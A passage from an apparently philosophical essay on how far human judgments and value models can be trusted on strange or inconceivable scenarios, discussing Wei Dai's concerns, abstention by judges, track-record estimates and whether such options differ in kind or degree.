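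Testers can reduce errors in human verdicts on outlandish cases by asking judges to state what would happen in the story before they evaluate it. Testers can't just avoid these cases, because they are often the only way to separate features that always occur together. Before ventilators, somebody who wanted to know whether heartbeat or brain function mattered would have had to invent a patient who had one without the other. Human verdicts are therefore often least dependable on the cases that best reveal splintering.

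Machine learning systems often fail when conditions differ from their training, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, sees no reason why human values should be immune. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations, and that advanced AI could take them outside it by giving them new powers too quickly or by producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. If he is right, human judgments become unreliable even for many scenarios that people can still understand.

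One objection is that careful reasoning has served people well in environments very different from those in which they evolved, even if quick reactions may fail in new conditions. Wei Dai accepts that reasoning may eventually lead to the right answers, but doubts that it does so quickly or for most people. A deeper objection is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard. Dai answers that some values are more arbitrary than others. A considered view about pain has a better claim to be someone's real value than the answer they happen to give about a situation unlike anything they know.

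He also suggests that people evaluate their mental picture of a situation instead of the situation itself, so they may be unable to evaluate one they can't picture. If forced to choose between two options, they will still pick one, and testers will record that choice as the correct answer. Testers should let judges say that they can't judge a case. If the share of such answers rises from 2 percent on ordinary scenarios to 40 percent on strange ones, scores on the remaining cases no longer represent the strange scenarios as a group.

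### Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

People can have reasonable expectations about options they can't conceive of. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that people can plan for possibilities they aren't yet aware of. Someone who has often been surprised can expect more surprises and include a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", in their decisions.

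Developers could use a value model's record to estimate how reliable it is on options nobody anticipated. Suppose they find 40 past cases in which the model ranked such an option and people later came to understand it. If the model was right in 34 of them, they could expect it to be right about 85 percent of the time on similar surprises. This is better evidence than a score on scenarios that somebody wrote for a test, because nobody chose the surprises in advance.

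But the record contains only surprises that people eventually understood. Suppose nobody ever understands a fifth of future surprises. The model's overall accuracy could then be as low as 68 percent, if it gets all of those wrong, or as high as 88 percent, if it gets them all right. A longer record wouldn't help the developers narrow that range or learn whether the share is a fifth or a hundredth. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since a single mistake about an option with enormous consequences could outweigh all the correct rankings.

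### A difference in kind or of degree?

Someone who thinks that inconceivable options differ in kind can point out that every known success of generalization, including those in the stand-in experiments, is one that somebody could check. No success beyond the conception limit could enter this record, so the record can't show that such successes are common. Wolpert gives a reason to expect something truly new, which is that the range of kinds of mental ability across all species has grown over the history of life. He expects future organisms to have kinds that no living species has. A species that knew the world only by smell could test a guide on a million smells and learn nothing about how the guide judges colors. Mistakes about inconceivable options would also be harder to correct, because people might not recognize the results as bad, and a system that searches for high scores would tend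 to select the options that the model overrates.

One reason to think the difference is one of degree is that the conception limit is a limit on people, and nothing in a model's training marks where it lies. The limit also differs from person to person. A transplant surgeon can judge options that a layperson can't follow, and nobody expects a model's judgment to change abruptly where the layperson's understanding ends. The limit has also moved over time, and IVF is now easy to judge. In the experiments with weak teachers, strong students often outperformed their teachers, although by much less on preferences than on other language tasks, so learning doesn't always stop at the judge's limit. On this view, accuracy may well drop for options beyond the limit, but only because they are less like the training cases, and test scores gradually become weaker evidence.

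The two sides disagree most about what would make an inconceivable option good or bad. Suppose a strange form of life is good because those who live it suffer less, understand more and want it to continue. Human judgments about suffering, understanding and consent are then relevant to judging it. But if it is good because of something no human has ever cared about, those judgments are not evidence about that part of its value. A model could learn at most a general rule from them, such as giving weight to what those affected want.

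History gives some support to the milder view. Most changes that people now regard as moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and laws against cruelty to animals, extended an existing concern to beings whom earlier generations had left out. They didn't require anyone to recognize an entirely new kind of value. But this evidence has the same gap as the record of surprises, because people can count only the changes they could understand.
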